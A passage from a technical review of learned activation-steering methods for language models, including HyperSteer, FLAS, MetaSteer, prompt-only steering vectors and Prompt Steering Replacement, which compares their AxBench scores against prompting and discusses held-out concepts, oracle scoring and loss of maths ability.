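| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and instruction text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
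| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On held-in concepts, the cross-attention version of HyperSteer closes 105% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B and 104% on Gemma-2-9B, which puts it above prompting on the AxBench leaderboard. Its leads are only 0.011 and 0.016, respectively, so it is safer to call this a tie.

On held-out concepts, HyperSteer scores about 0.155 below prompting on both models, which is 80% of the prompt's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one. The abstract's claim that HyperSteer is on par with prompting holds only for concepts it trained on. Prompting, which involves no training, scores slightly higher on the held-out concepts than on the trained ones, so the held-out concepts are probably not harder to steer toward.

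The share of the gap closed is undefined for held-out concepts, because ReFT-r1 can't produce a vector for a concept without training on it. HyperSteer looks better in a looser comparison with RePS. On Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector scored 0.892 with 72 pairs of answers for each concept, while HyperSteer scored 0.934 with only a description of each concept. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored about the same, at 0.606 and 0.608. Although the concepts differ, this is a strong result for a method that needs no examples of the new concept.

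However, HyperSteer still seems to need a search for the steering factor. Sun and colleagues used AxBench's evaluation code, and for their sample answers they used the factor that scored best during evaluation. A new concept would then still require trial answers and a judge to rate them, while prompting requires neither.

### A different vector for every instruction

The three versions of HyperSteer differ in what they take from the instruction. The simplest takes only the concept description as input, so it produces one fixed vector per concept, as ordinary steering methods do. Another version adds the text of the instruction after the description. The cross-attention version uses the steered model's activations on the instruction instead of its text.

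With only the description, HyperSteer produces one fixed direction per concept. On the smaller model, it does no better than ReFT-r1 (0.512 against 0.509). On the larger one it reaches 0.751, well below the 0.892 of RePS vectors, which researchers trained separately for each concept. HyperSteer closes 1% of the gap to prompting on the smaller model and 27% on the larger, compared with 44% and 59% for RePS.

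The tie with the prompt therefore depends on letting the vector change with the instruction, which raises the held-in score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.751 to 1.091. Sun and colleagues removed some layers from the cross-attention version to keep the networks about equal in size, so extra parameters probably don't explain the gain. Adding the instruction as text helps much less than cross-attention. Perhaps the activations at layer 20 contain information about the model's upcoming answer, and the hypernetwork cannot easily work out that information from the words.

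Like the steering vectors in the original benchmark, HyperSteer adds a single direction to every token of an answer, but its direction for a given concept changes from one answer to another. The direction for the bridge in an answer about Python differs from the one in an answer about drying herbs, so a researcher who wants to inspect "the bridge vector" will find many of them.

Sun and colleagues generated 2,500 vectors, 250 for each of ten held-out concepts, and found that vectors for the same concept pointed in similar directions even when the instructions differed. The instruction seems to adjust the concept's direction rather than replace it. Vectors for different concepts were also more alike than in the description-only version, which suggests that part of each vector depends on the instruction rather than the concept.

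### The held-out score keeps rising with more concepts

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets ranging from 10 concepts to the full set of about 16,000. Each doubling of the number of concepts raises the held-out score by roughly the same amount. The cross-attention version scores highest at every size.

If the trend continues, the next improvement after 16,000 concepts will require another 16,000, but HyperSteer had already used every concept in AxBench's list except the held-out ones. Sun and colleagues consider the limited number and quality of the concepts a main weakness and suggest collecting better ones from people.

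A deeper hypernetwork also helps more with new concepts than with those seen in training. On Gemma-2-2B, going from 2 layers to 20 raised the held-out score from 0.549 to 0.623 and the held-in score from 0.707 to 0.733. Starting from the language model's weights rather than random ones helped more with held-in concepts, raising their score by 0.132, compared with 0.041 for held-out concepts. These tests used just ten concepts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

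### Moving an activation in several steps

HyperSteer varies its vector between instructions but applies the same one throughout an answer. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that this is still too restrictive, and that the edit should depend on each token's activation and take place in several steps. Their method, FLAS, learns a velocity field v(h, t, c), a function that takes an activation h, a time t and a concept description c, and outputs the direction and speed at which the activation should move.

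Following such a field exactly would require infinitely many tiny moves. FLAS uses Euler's method, which makes a few larger ones: compute the velocity, move in that direction for a short time, and compute the velocity again at the new position. With N steps and a total time T, each step is

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

By default, N is 3 and T is 2, so each step adds two thirds of the current velocity. Suppose an activation of only two numbers starts at (1, 1), where the velocity is (3, 0). The first step moves it to (3, 1). If the velocity there is (1.5, 1.5), the second step moves it to (4, 2). If the velocity is then (0, 3), the last step moves it to (4, 4). The path starts along the first axis and bends toward the second. An activation that started elsewhere would follow a different path.

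If v were the same for every activation and every time, the three steps would add up to T · v. Ordinary steering with a factor of T is therefore a special case of FLAS, and T controls the strength.

A single transformer block computes v. Each activation attends first to the concept description through cross-attention, then to the activations of earlier tokens, and then passes through a small feedforward network. In HyperSteer's cross-attention, by contrast, the description attends to the instruction. FLAS repeats its block's computation for every token it generates, so it can steer a word in the middle of an explanation differently from a word that introduces the bridge. When Jin and colleagues compared the total edits at different tokens of the same text, the average cosine similarity was 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

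FLAS trains the block by imitation on AxBench's 16,000-concept set, using only answers that contain the concept. Each training step draws T at random between 0.5 and 2, much as RePS training draws a random steering factor. Training also penalises the network when its velocities for different concepts point the same way. Without this penalty, the held-out score on Gemma-2-2B fell from 1.015 to 0.932. Since FLAS uses no preference pairs, its results suggest that imitation was not the main limit on earlier methods.

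Flow-based steering improves with more steps, but barely after the third. Its held-out score on Gemma-2-2B is 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. Even the one-step version scores far above HyperSteer's 0.608, so more than half of the difference between the two methods must come from something other than the number of steps, perhaps from editing each token separately. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved paths that vary by token. The flow they trained has such paths and does worse with fewer steps, but other good solutions might not have them.

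### FLAS against a copied prompt score

Jin and colleagues claim that FLAS is the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Their results are as follows.

| Model and concepts | FLAS | Prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, held-in | 1.025 | 0.731 | 0.294 |
| 2B, held-out | 1.015 | 0.762 | 0.253 |
| 9B, held-in | 1.185 | 1.075 | 0.110 |
| 9B, held-out | 1.113 | 1.091 | 0.022 |

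FLAS used T = 2 for every concept, with no search for the best strength. This test is stricter than the usual one for steering methods, and it allows a fair comparison with the prompt.

However, Jin and colleagues copied the prompt baseline's scores from the AxBench and HyperSteer papers rather than rerunning it, and their own tests differed from those in at least two ways. HyperSteer's list of held-out concepts was not public, so they held out 500 of their own and tested on 100. They also allowed FLAS up to 256 tokens per answer, while AxBench's limit is 128. Wu, Yu and colleagues had found that prompting scores higher on nearly every Gemma model when answers can be longer, so the copied scores may be too low for this comparison.

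On Gemma-2-2B, the lead of 0.253 is probably too large for these differences to explain. Jin and colleagues also tested FLAS on all 500 of their held-out concepts on this model and got 1.003, so the choice of 100 made little difference. On Gemma-2-9B, a 2% rise in the prompt's score would erase the lead of 0.022. That lead is also smaller than the sampling error of about 0.04 that they estimated for an average over 100 concepts on the smaller model. FLAS therefore clearly beats the copied prompt score on held-out concepts on the small model and ties with it on the large one.

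The copied figures at least seem reproducible. Bao and colleagues wrote new steering prompts with the same procedure and got 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as the original 1.075. A similar rerun with FLAS's concepts and answer length would settle the question.

Jin and colleagues did run the prompt for six case studies, which they chose to show FLAS succeeding where prompting fails. The judge gave all six prompted answers a zero for the concept. Some of FLAS's successes are odd. When the concept was "numerical references or identifiers" and the question was about Nietzsche's influence, FLAS produced a made-up scoring framework for his ideas, with codes such as "A10B5". The judge gave this answer full marks for following the instruction, and its steering score was 1.2. AxBench rewards including the concept, and none of its three scores measures whether the answer is true. In another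 case, the concept was time expressions and the task was a business proposal. The prompted answer scored zero for the concept even though it contained "For years", while FLAS scored 1 with "Over the years" and a few similar phrases.

### A later claim with its own prompt run

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a much larger lead over prompting on new concepts, using prompt scores from its own runs. Its method scored 1.51 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.05 for the prompt, and 1.52 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.24.

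MetaSteer is a LoRA that changes the attention weights in every layer rather than editing activations directly. It is trained on preference pairs from thousands of concepts at once. The user writes the concept under a heading in the message, next to the instruction, so the model receives the description as text. MetaSteer is therefore better described as finetuning a model to follow a simple steering prompt. Its results show that a model with a description in its input can exceed AxBench's prompting scores, but they are not evidence about steering vectors.

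MetaSteer also calculates its scores differently from AxBench. Its published totals match, up to rounding, the harmonic mean of the three *average* scores, while AxBench calculates a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages those. If half of the answers score 2 on everything and the other half score 0 for the concept and 2 for the rest, AxBench's method gives 1.0. Averaging first gives scores of 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5. This probably explains most of the difference between prompting's 1.05 in MetaSteer and its 0.731 in AxBench. Comparisons within MetaSteer's results are still fair, but its 1.51 isn't comparable with FLAS's 1.015.

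The same experiments cast some doubt on FLAS's result for another model family. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on a version of Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts, but they compared this with the prompt's 0.762 on a different model, Gemma-2-2B. When Jafari and colleagues ran the prompt on Qwen3-4B, it scored 1.53 on their scale, compared with 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B. By AxBench's formula, the prompt scores 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B, so it would probably score higher than that on Qwen3-4B and beat FLAS's 0.960.

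### How new a held-out concept is

HyperSteer and FLAS were both trained on labels of sparse autoencoder features, and their held-out concepts are other labels from the same collection. Such collections contain many near-duplicates because an autoencoder often splits what a person would call one concept into several features (feature splitting), and the automatic labels for these features are very similar.

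Some of the concept labels in the two papers are closely related. One of FLAS's case studies uses "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", and two others use "numerical references or identifiers". HyperSteer's ten-concept test set includes "instances of specific time references or moments within the text", while FLAS's examples include "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". Training a network on one label from such a pair also prepares it well for the other. Jin and colleagues picked their held-out concepts at random, which doesn't keep closely related concepts out of the training set.

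*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such relatives are. To get a list of distinct concepts for training a new kind of language model, it grouped 16,261 usable features from a Gemma-3-4B autoencoder by their descriptions. Merging near-synonyms and then combining related groups left 2,074 units, or about eight features each. Features in the same unit are related but not always synonymous, and the numbers may not carry over to AxBench, which uses different autoencoders.

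If AxBench's 16,000 labels also came in groups of eight, a held-out label would have a relative among 500 randomly chosen training concepts roughly 20% of the time. That chance would rise to about 59% with 1,900 concepts and 95% with 5,500, and with the full set practically every held-out label would have a relative. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on sets of about these sizes. Its held-out score on Gemma-2-2B passed the prompt's somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and kept rising up to 16,000, as one might also expect if held-out labels were gaining relatives. The rising curves for HyperSteer and FLAS could therefore reflect better generalisation, or just a training set that covers the label list more densely.

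Some evidence goes against the more sceptical reading. HyperSteer's score drops by around 0.15 from held-in to held-out concepts, which would be strange if the held-out ones were just rewordings. FLAS loses 0.072 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.010 on Gemma-2-2B. A better test would sort the held-out concepts by their similarity to the nearest training label and check whether the score drops for the least similar ones.

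Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of concept in the list. Stanford NLP acknowledged in the original AxBench paper that the automatic labels lean toward concepts visible in individual tokens and miss more abstract ones. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, programming and the web account for 20% of the 500 AxBench concepts it used, and none of the 500 is a response language or output format. People often ask for these in prompts.

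Jafari and colleagues did test MetaSteer on one of them, using descriptions that tell the model to respond in a particular language. Their Gemma-2-2B version, trained only on AxBench concepts, scored 85.8 out of 100 on a benchmark for this task, compared with 81.1 for the best previously reported method. But MetaSteer puts the description in the model's input, and Gemma can already follow a written request to change language. HyperSteer and FLAS would have to produce the same change through the activations at one layer.

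## Prompt-only steering vectors that learn their own strength

FLAS needs no search for a steering factor, but it relies on a network trained on thousands of concepts. An ordinary steering vector is trained on 72 examples of a single concept, and Bao and colleagues removed the factor search for these vectors by training the factor together with the direction. They also add the vector to only four prompt tokens, whereas the usual full-sequence vector is added to every token of the prompt and the answer. They call the result a prompt-only steering vector, or PrOSV.

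The best version of PrOSV scores 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, above the prompt's 0.698. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, it scores 0.905, well below the prompt's 1.075. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scores 1.102 and the prompt scores 1.060, but this lead is about as large as its margin of error. On longer inputs, the prompt beats PrOSV by a wide margin on all three models.

### What goes wrong with the usual vector

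Bao and colleagues object that the factor search is computationally demanding and brittle, and that a full-sequence vector interferes with each word as the model writes it, even when the factor is well chosen.

In an example from Bao's (2026) blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, the concept was "references to video and multimedia content", and the user asked about Rolf Dobelli's book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*. With a full-sequence vector, the model wrote that the book itself contains videos. With PrOSV, it described the book as a source of material for videos about common fallacies, which makes sense. AxBench's judge does not score truth, so it could easily give both answers the same score.

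### Training the factor together with the direction

Training at a fixed factor of 1 fails on Gemma-2-2B, as it did on Gemma-2-9B. A vector trained this way scored only 0.072 on the 2B model. Bao's explanation is that a fixed vector is too simple an edit to make up for poor starting values. An edit that depends on the activation, such as LoReFT, can partly make up for them.

Splitting the edit into a factor α and a direction w adds nothing to what it can express, because their product is still one fixed vector. But it does change how training moves. If one step changes α by Δα and w by Δw, the edit changes by

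Δ(α · w) = Δα · w + α · Δw + Δα · Δw

Bao and colleagues want each entry of all three terms to stay at a moderate size as the model's width n, the number of entries in an activation, becomes very large. If a term grew with n, training would become unstable, and if it shrank toward zero, the factor or the direction would hardly learn.

The optimiser is Adam, which rescales the gradients so that each step moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate. The last term is therefore about as large as the product of the two learning rates, and this product has to stay constant as n grows. If the rate for the direction halves in a wider model, the rate for the factor should double. The other two terms require that neither α nor the entries of w start at a size that grows faster with n than the matching learning rate.

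Several choices satisfy these conditions. Bao and colleagues scale the starting entries and learning rate of the direction w as 1/√n, and the starting value and learning rate of the factor α as √n. If both tuning constants are 1, the entries of w start at around 0.02 and α starts at 50 in a model of width 2,500, so the edit changes each entry of an activation by about 1. At a width of 10,000, the entries of w start at around 0.01 and α starts at 100, so the change is still about 1.

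The training procedure is then short:

1. Draw the entries of w from a normal distribution with variance λ/n, and set α to β√n.
2. Add α · w to the activations of the chosen tokens, and compute the loss on some training answers.
3. Update w and α, each at its own learning rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends, then steer with the final α and w.

Bao and colleagues train their vectors with either an imitation loss or the first half of the RePS loss, which is based on M₊. They dropped the other half, which teaches a vector to suppress its concept, so their preference-trained vectors differ from RePS vectors in both the loss and how they get their factor.

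The theory describes how the settings should change with width but not how large they should be, so Bao and colleagues ran a grid search for each model, scoring the candidates on three concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, the learning rate they chose for PrOSV's factor was 0.1 when training by imitation and 20 when training on preference pairs. The theory can't explain this 200-fold difference, because the width is the same in both cases. The advantage is that the grid search is needed only once for each layer of a model, and every vector trained afterwards comes with its own factor.

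### How an edit to the prompt reaches the answer

A language model draws on the prompt for every word of its answer, through attention. In each layer, the model computes two vectors from every token's activation, a key and a value. A later token compares a vector of its own, the query, with all the earlier keys. Better matches receive larger weights, which add up to 1, and the token takes in a weighted sum of the values:

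attention output = Σ aⱼ · valueⱼ

The model stores keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word. PrOSV adds its vector at one layer while the model processes the prompt, so all later layers store altered keys and values for the edited tokens. Every answer token picks up some of the change through attention. If its attention weight on an edited token is 0.1, it receives a tenth of the change in that token's value, and the altered key can also raise or lower the weight itself. Editing the last prompt token also affects the answer more directly, because the model predicts the first word of the answer from that token's activation.

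Changing the cache alone is not enough. Bao and colleagues also tried an existing method that directly edits the stored keys and values, and that computes its edits from differences between contrasting prompts instead of training. It scored 0.180 on Qwen2.5-32B with ten concepts, although they tried only one strength setting.

PrOSV normally edits the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. On the Gemma models, these are formatting tokens that appear in every conversation, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, so PrOSV doesn't edit the words of the question. This may explain why, in Bao's post, PrOSV and a rank-1 version of LoReFT trained on the same concept learned at almost the same pace and ended up with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.96). LoReFT's edit can vary with the activation, but the activation at formatting tokens is roughly the same every time.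 LoReFT's lower AxBench scores therefore probably come from its higher rank or its use of four layers, not from editing only the prompt.

Full-sequence vectors and PrOSV vectors for the same concepts have a cosine similarity below 0.25, so a trained full-sequence vector would not work if it were moved to the prompt. Bao and colleagues compared the two in a case study with one concept and a question about baking a cake. The full-sequence vector made some attention heads give almost no weight to the words of the question, while PrOSV left the attention pattern close to normal.

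They also compared different places to edit, using ten concepts and three random seeds. Each cell below gives the best steering score across a grid of training settings, followed by the best concept score, which may come from a different setting.

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
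| First four | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

Editing the whole prompt brings in the concept most strongly but gives the lowest steering scores on all three models, presumably because the edit obscures the question. Editing only prompt tokens is clearly enough to get the concept into the answer. Whether four or eight tokens are edited matters much less, and differences of 0.01 to 0.03 over ten concepts are too small to show that four is better.

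### Scores on the full benchmark

Bao and colleagues then ran the method on AxBench's 500 concepts for each Gemma model and on 100 concepts for Qwen, with the usual limit of 128 tokens per answer. "Searched" and "learned" refer to the steering factor.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Full-sequence, imitation, searched | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
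| Full-sequence, imitation, learned | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| PrOSV, imitation, learned | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Full-sequence, RePS, searched | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Full-sequence, preference, learned | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV, preference, learned | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

On Gemma-2-9B, PrOSV closes 62% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt, and RePS had already closed 59%. Their scores differ by 0.013, which is well within the range RePS showed when it was rerun with different splits of the test instructions, so PrOSV's advantage on this model is that it matches RePS without a factor search. On Gemma-2-2B, PrOSV beats the prompt by 0.105, a large enough lead to trust with 500 concepts.

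PrOSV's lead of 0.042 on Qwen is much less certain, and it is safer to call it a tie. The standard deviation of scores across concepts was 0.338 for PrOSV and 0.240 for the prompt. With 100 concepts, and treating the two sets of scores as independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.04, which is nearly as large as the lead. PrOSV trained by imitation scored slightly below the prompt, so the direction of the difference depends on the training loss.

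Restricting the edit to the prompt helped far more on Qwen than on Gemma. With preference training, it added 0.120 to the score on Qwen and 0.034 and 0.019 on the two Gemma models. However, the full-sequence baselines on Qwen may be too low, because Bao and colleagues had to find suitable ranges of factors for them and acknowledge that their tuning may not be optimal. In one attempt with larger training factors, the preference-trained vector scored only about 0.555.

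In the table, prompting's lead over PrOSV doesn't grow consistently with model size. The prompt trails PrOSV by 0.105 on the 2B model, leads by 0.170 on the 9B model and trails by 0.042 on the 32B model. But only the 2B and 9B models belong to the same family, so the reversal on the 32B Qwen model may have as much to do with its family as with its size.

PrOSV is also less consistent than prompting. On Gemma-2-2B, the imitation version's ten worst concepts were all about code or mathematics, and it scored zero on seven of them, including "end-of-comment markers in code". Code and mathematics concepts make up only about a third of that subset.

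### What an oracle score adds

For vectors with a searched factor, Bao and colleagues sometimes report two scores. The fair score follows AxBench's rule of choosing the factor on half of the instructions and scoring on the other half. The oracle score uses all ten instructions for both steps, which amounts to picking the best factor after seeing the test results.

| Vector with a searched factor | Fair score | Oracle score | Prompt |
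|---|---|---|---|
| RePS, Gemma-2-9B (rerun) | 0.877 | 1.022 | 1.079 |
| Imitation, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.798 | 0.952 | 1.060 |
| RePS, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.947 | 1.138 | 1.060 |

The oracle choice adds between 0.145 and 0.191. On Qwen, this puts RePS in first place, moving it from 0.113 below the prompt to 0.078 above it and past PrOSV's 1.102. Reporting oracle scores could therefore make a vector appear to beat prompting when it loses under AxBench's own rule.

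Some of the increase is luck, which AxBench's split is meant to remove, but some may be real, because choosing a factor from ten answers is more reliable than choosing from five. With a perfect way of choosing factors, RePS would probably land between its two scores.

None of this inflates PrOSV's results, because PrOSV learns one factor for each concept during training and does not choose it on the test instructions.

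### Damage to maths and general knowledge

A steered model should still perform well on ordinary tasks. Bao and colleagues tested this on short versions of two standard benchmarks: tinyMMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and tinyGSM8K, which has school maths problems. They steered each model toward 50 concepts and averaged the accuracy. The figures below are percentages, and both kinds of vector were trained on preference pairs.

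| Model and test | No steering | Prompt | Full-sequence vector | PrOSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, tinyMMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 37.8 | 51.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tinyGSM8K | 79.0 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tinyMMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tinyGSM8K | 93.0 | 88.6 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, tinyMMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, tinyGSM8K | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.9 | 79.2 |

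Models steered with full-sequence vectors lose almost all of their ability to solve the maths problems. PrOSV does much better, but accuracy still falls by 18 to 29 percentage points. Prompting does the least damage on every model. Some of the losses on maths come from strict marking. When the concept concerned code, a steered model sometimes wrote a correct program instead of the answer, and Bao and colleagues counted that as wrong.

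Part of PrOSV's advantage over full-sequence vectors may come from weaker steering. When Bao and colleagues halved the factor of full-sequence vectors trained by imitation, maths accuracy rose from 8.6% to 75.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 6.6% to 82.0% on Qwen. PrOSV trained the same way scored lower, at 68.4% and 78.2% respectively.

But halving the factor left these vectors very easy to override. In another test, the user told the model to avoid the concept, and the steering method had to make the concept appear anyway. On Gemma-2-9B, the full-sequence vector trained by imitation scored 0.791 at full strength and 0.124 at half strength, while PrOSV scored 0.582 and the prompt 0.080. PrOSV is therefore a reasonable compromise between the full-strength vector, which ruins the model's arithmetic, and the half-strength one, which a user can easily override.

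### Longer inputs

AxBench's instructions average fewer than 20 tokens, so four edited tokens are a sizeable part of the prompt. The maths problems come with five worked examples, which bring the input to about 1,000 tokens, and the model can reply with up to 512 tokens. Bao and colleagues also had the judge give these answers steering scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
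| Prompt | 1.029 | 1.333 | 1.472 |
| Full-sequence vector, preference | 0.696 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| PrOSV, preference | 0.389 | 0.581 | 1.077 |

On the two Gemma models, PrOSV falls behind even the full-sequence vector because it often fails to bring in the concept at all. Its average concept score on Gemma-2-2B is 0.358 out of 2, against 1.424 for the full-sequence vector. The answer tokens now have far more text to attend to, which probably leaves less weight for the four edited tokens. The low concept score also means that PrOSV's better maths results on Gemma-2-2B come largely from answers it barely steered.

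On Qwen, by contrast, PrOSV's concept score is not far below the full-sequence vector's (1.023 against 1.276), and its instruction-following score is much higher (1.923 against 1.124).

Prompting still scores 0.395 higher than PrOSV on Qwen, although PrOSV scored slightly higher on that model in the main test. Prompting's score also rises from Gemma-2-9B to Qwen in this test, whereas on AxBench it stayed at about 1.07. The 128-token limit may have hidden some of the larger model's advantage, since prompting tends to score higher with longer answers. Bao and colleagues have released their vectors for all three models, so other researchers could rerun the AxBench comparison on Qwen with a longer limit.

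## Prompt Steering Replacement, which copies what a prompt does inside the model

A prompt also works by changing activations. After a request to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the activation of every later token differs from what it would have been without the request. Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs measured this difference and trained a small module to reproduce it without the prompt. They call the method Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) and describe it in *Steer Like the LLM*, published in May 2026.

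The version of PSR that edits every layer scores 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Versions that edit a single layer score below prompting on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute PSR's success to steering some tokens more strongly than others, as a prompt does. But on the larger model, a module that steers every token equally does nearly as well when editing every layer and just as well when editing one.

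### What a prompt does to each token

To measure the effect of a steering prompt, take an answer that the model wrote with the prompt in place and run the model over that answer twice, once with the prompt in front of the question and once without it. For each token i, subtract one activation from the other:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the steering prompt) − hᵢ(without it)

Both runs contain the same question and answer, so only the steering prompt can cause the difference. A perfect replacement would add Δᵢ to each activation, making the model behave as if it had read the prompt.

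An ordinary steering vector can do this only if Δᵢ has the same direction and length for every token. Heyman and Vandeputte kept the assumption of a constant direction but found that the length varies. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, or to flatter the user and agree with everything, Δᵢ was large on some tokens and almost zero on others. It tended to be large on sentence punctuation and at points where the answer could still turn toward or away from flattery. Other traits and models showed similarly uneven patterns.

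A constant vector therefore pushes on many tokens that a prompt would barely affect. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a LessWrong post, makes the related argument that steering all tokens equally damages the model's general abilities. Its methods edit a token only when the activation falls on the misaligned side.

### A steering vector with a gate

PSR gives the steering vector a coefficient that depends on the token:

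h ← h + α · ReLU(h · g + b) · w

As before, w is the steering vector and α is the steering factor. The vector g and the number b form a gate, which uses the token's activation to set how much of w to add. Suppose w is (0, 2), g is (1, 0), b is −1 and α is 1. For a token with activation (3, 1), the gate gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the edit adds (0, 4). For a token with activation (0.5, 1), the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the activation doesn't change.

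PSR learns separate vectors for detection and steering, whereas ReFT-r1 uses one vector for both. PSR also uses a separate strength for every token, including when it steers new answers.

Heyman and Vandeputte use the attention mechanism to argue that a token's own activation should reveal how strongly an absent prompt would have affected it. Attention compares an answer token's query with the prompt's keys, and that query is computed from the token's own activation. If the prompt stays the same, a fixed vector g might stand in for its keys.

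The single-layer version has to supply, at one layer, everything the prompt would have contributed up to that point, and it cannot add what the prompt would contribute in later layers. The all-layer version makes a small edit at every layer (42 in Gemma-2-9B), each with its own w, g and b, so it can follow the prompt's contributions as they build up.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained both versions in two ways. The first matches activations, by minimising the squared difference between the activations that PSR produces and those that the prompt produces:

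loss = Σ (mean of ‖h(with PSR) − h(with the prompt)‖² over tokens)

The sum runs over all layers for the all-layer version, and over the edited layer and all later ones for the single-layer version. The second way only matches outputs, with the same imitation loss as ReFT-r1.

### The AxBench scores

Heyman and Vandeputte followed AxBench's usual setup, with 500 concepts per model. They also trained constant vectors, which have no gate, in the same ways.

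| Layers edited | Coefficient | Trained to match | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Constant | Outputs | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One | Token-specific | Outputs | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One | Constant | Activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One | Token-specific | Activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All | Constant | Outputs | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| All | Token-specific | Outputs | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| All | Constant | Activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
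| All | Token-specific | Activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | – | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The all-layer version trained to match activations closes 163% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B and 110% on Gemma-2-9B, beating the prompt by 0.140 and 0.045. The prompt scores in the table are the ones published in 2025. Heyman and Vandeputte got 0.720 and 1.054 when they scored the prompt themselves, which would make both leads slightly larger.

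The Prompt Steering Replacement paper describes these results as a new state of the art on both subsets. FLAS, which came out the same month, reports 1.025 and 1.185 on its held-in concepts, but it allowed answers twice as long.

The best single-layer versions of PSR close 49% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B and 61% on Gemma-2-9B, about as much as earlier methods with one vector per concept. On the 9B model at layer 20, PSR's constant vector scored 0.903, compared with 0.892 for RePS and 0.905 for PrOSV. On the 2B model, single-layer PSR scored 0.618 and RePS 0.606. These methods use very different training signals, so roughly 0.9 may be close to the limit for a single learned direction at layer 20 of the 9B model. HyperSteer scores higher at the same layer by producing a new vector for every instruction.

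Matching activations at one layer works well on Gemma-2-9B but badly on Gemma-2-2B. Layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model but more than three quarters of the way through the smaller one. An edit made that late has few layers left to take effect, which may explain why the activation-matched vectors on the smaller model so rarely introduce the concept.

### How much the token-specific strength adds

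On Gemma-2-9B at one layer, the gate adds nothing when the training matches activations: the constant vector scores 0.903 and PSR scores 0.900. This fits poorly with the idea that a steering method should copy the uneven strength of a prompt. It agrees with the RePS experiments, in which letting the steering factor vary from token to token hardly helped.

Most of the improvement on the large model comes from two other changes. Matching activations instead of outputs raises the constant single-layer vector's score from 0.633 to 0.903. Part of that rise reflects a weak starting point, since Wu, Yu and colleagues got 0.788 from an imitation vector with sampled factors and more tuning. Editing every layer raises the constant vector's score from 0.903 to 1.053. Adding the gate contributes the last 0.067, without which the method would only tie with the prompt.

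On Gemma-2-2B, the gate, which sets a separate steering strength for each token, raises the all-layer score by 0.088 when training matches activations but lowers it by 0.102 when training matches outputs.

A constant vector may do so well because the model's later layers correct it. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely each method copies a prompt's change to the activations, dividing the length of the error by the length of the prompt's change. A value of 0 is a perfect copy, and a value of 1 is no better than no steering. At the layer it edits, a constant vector scores above 1, so the activations there are further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering. A few layers later, the error falls below 1 and the strength of the change starts to vary across tokens much as it does with a prompt, apparently because the later layers redistribute the vector's uniform change.

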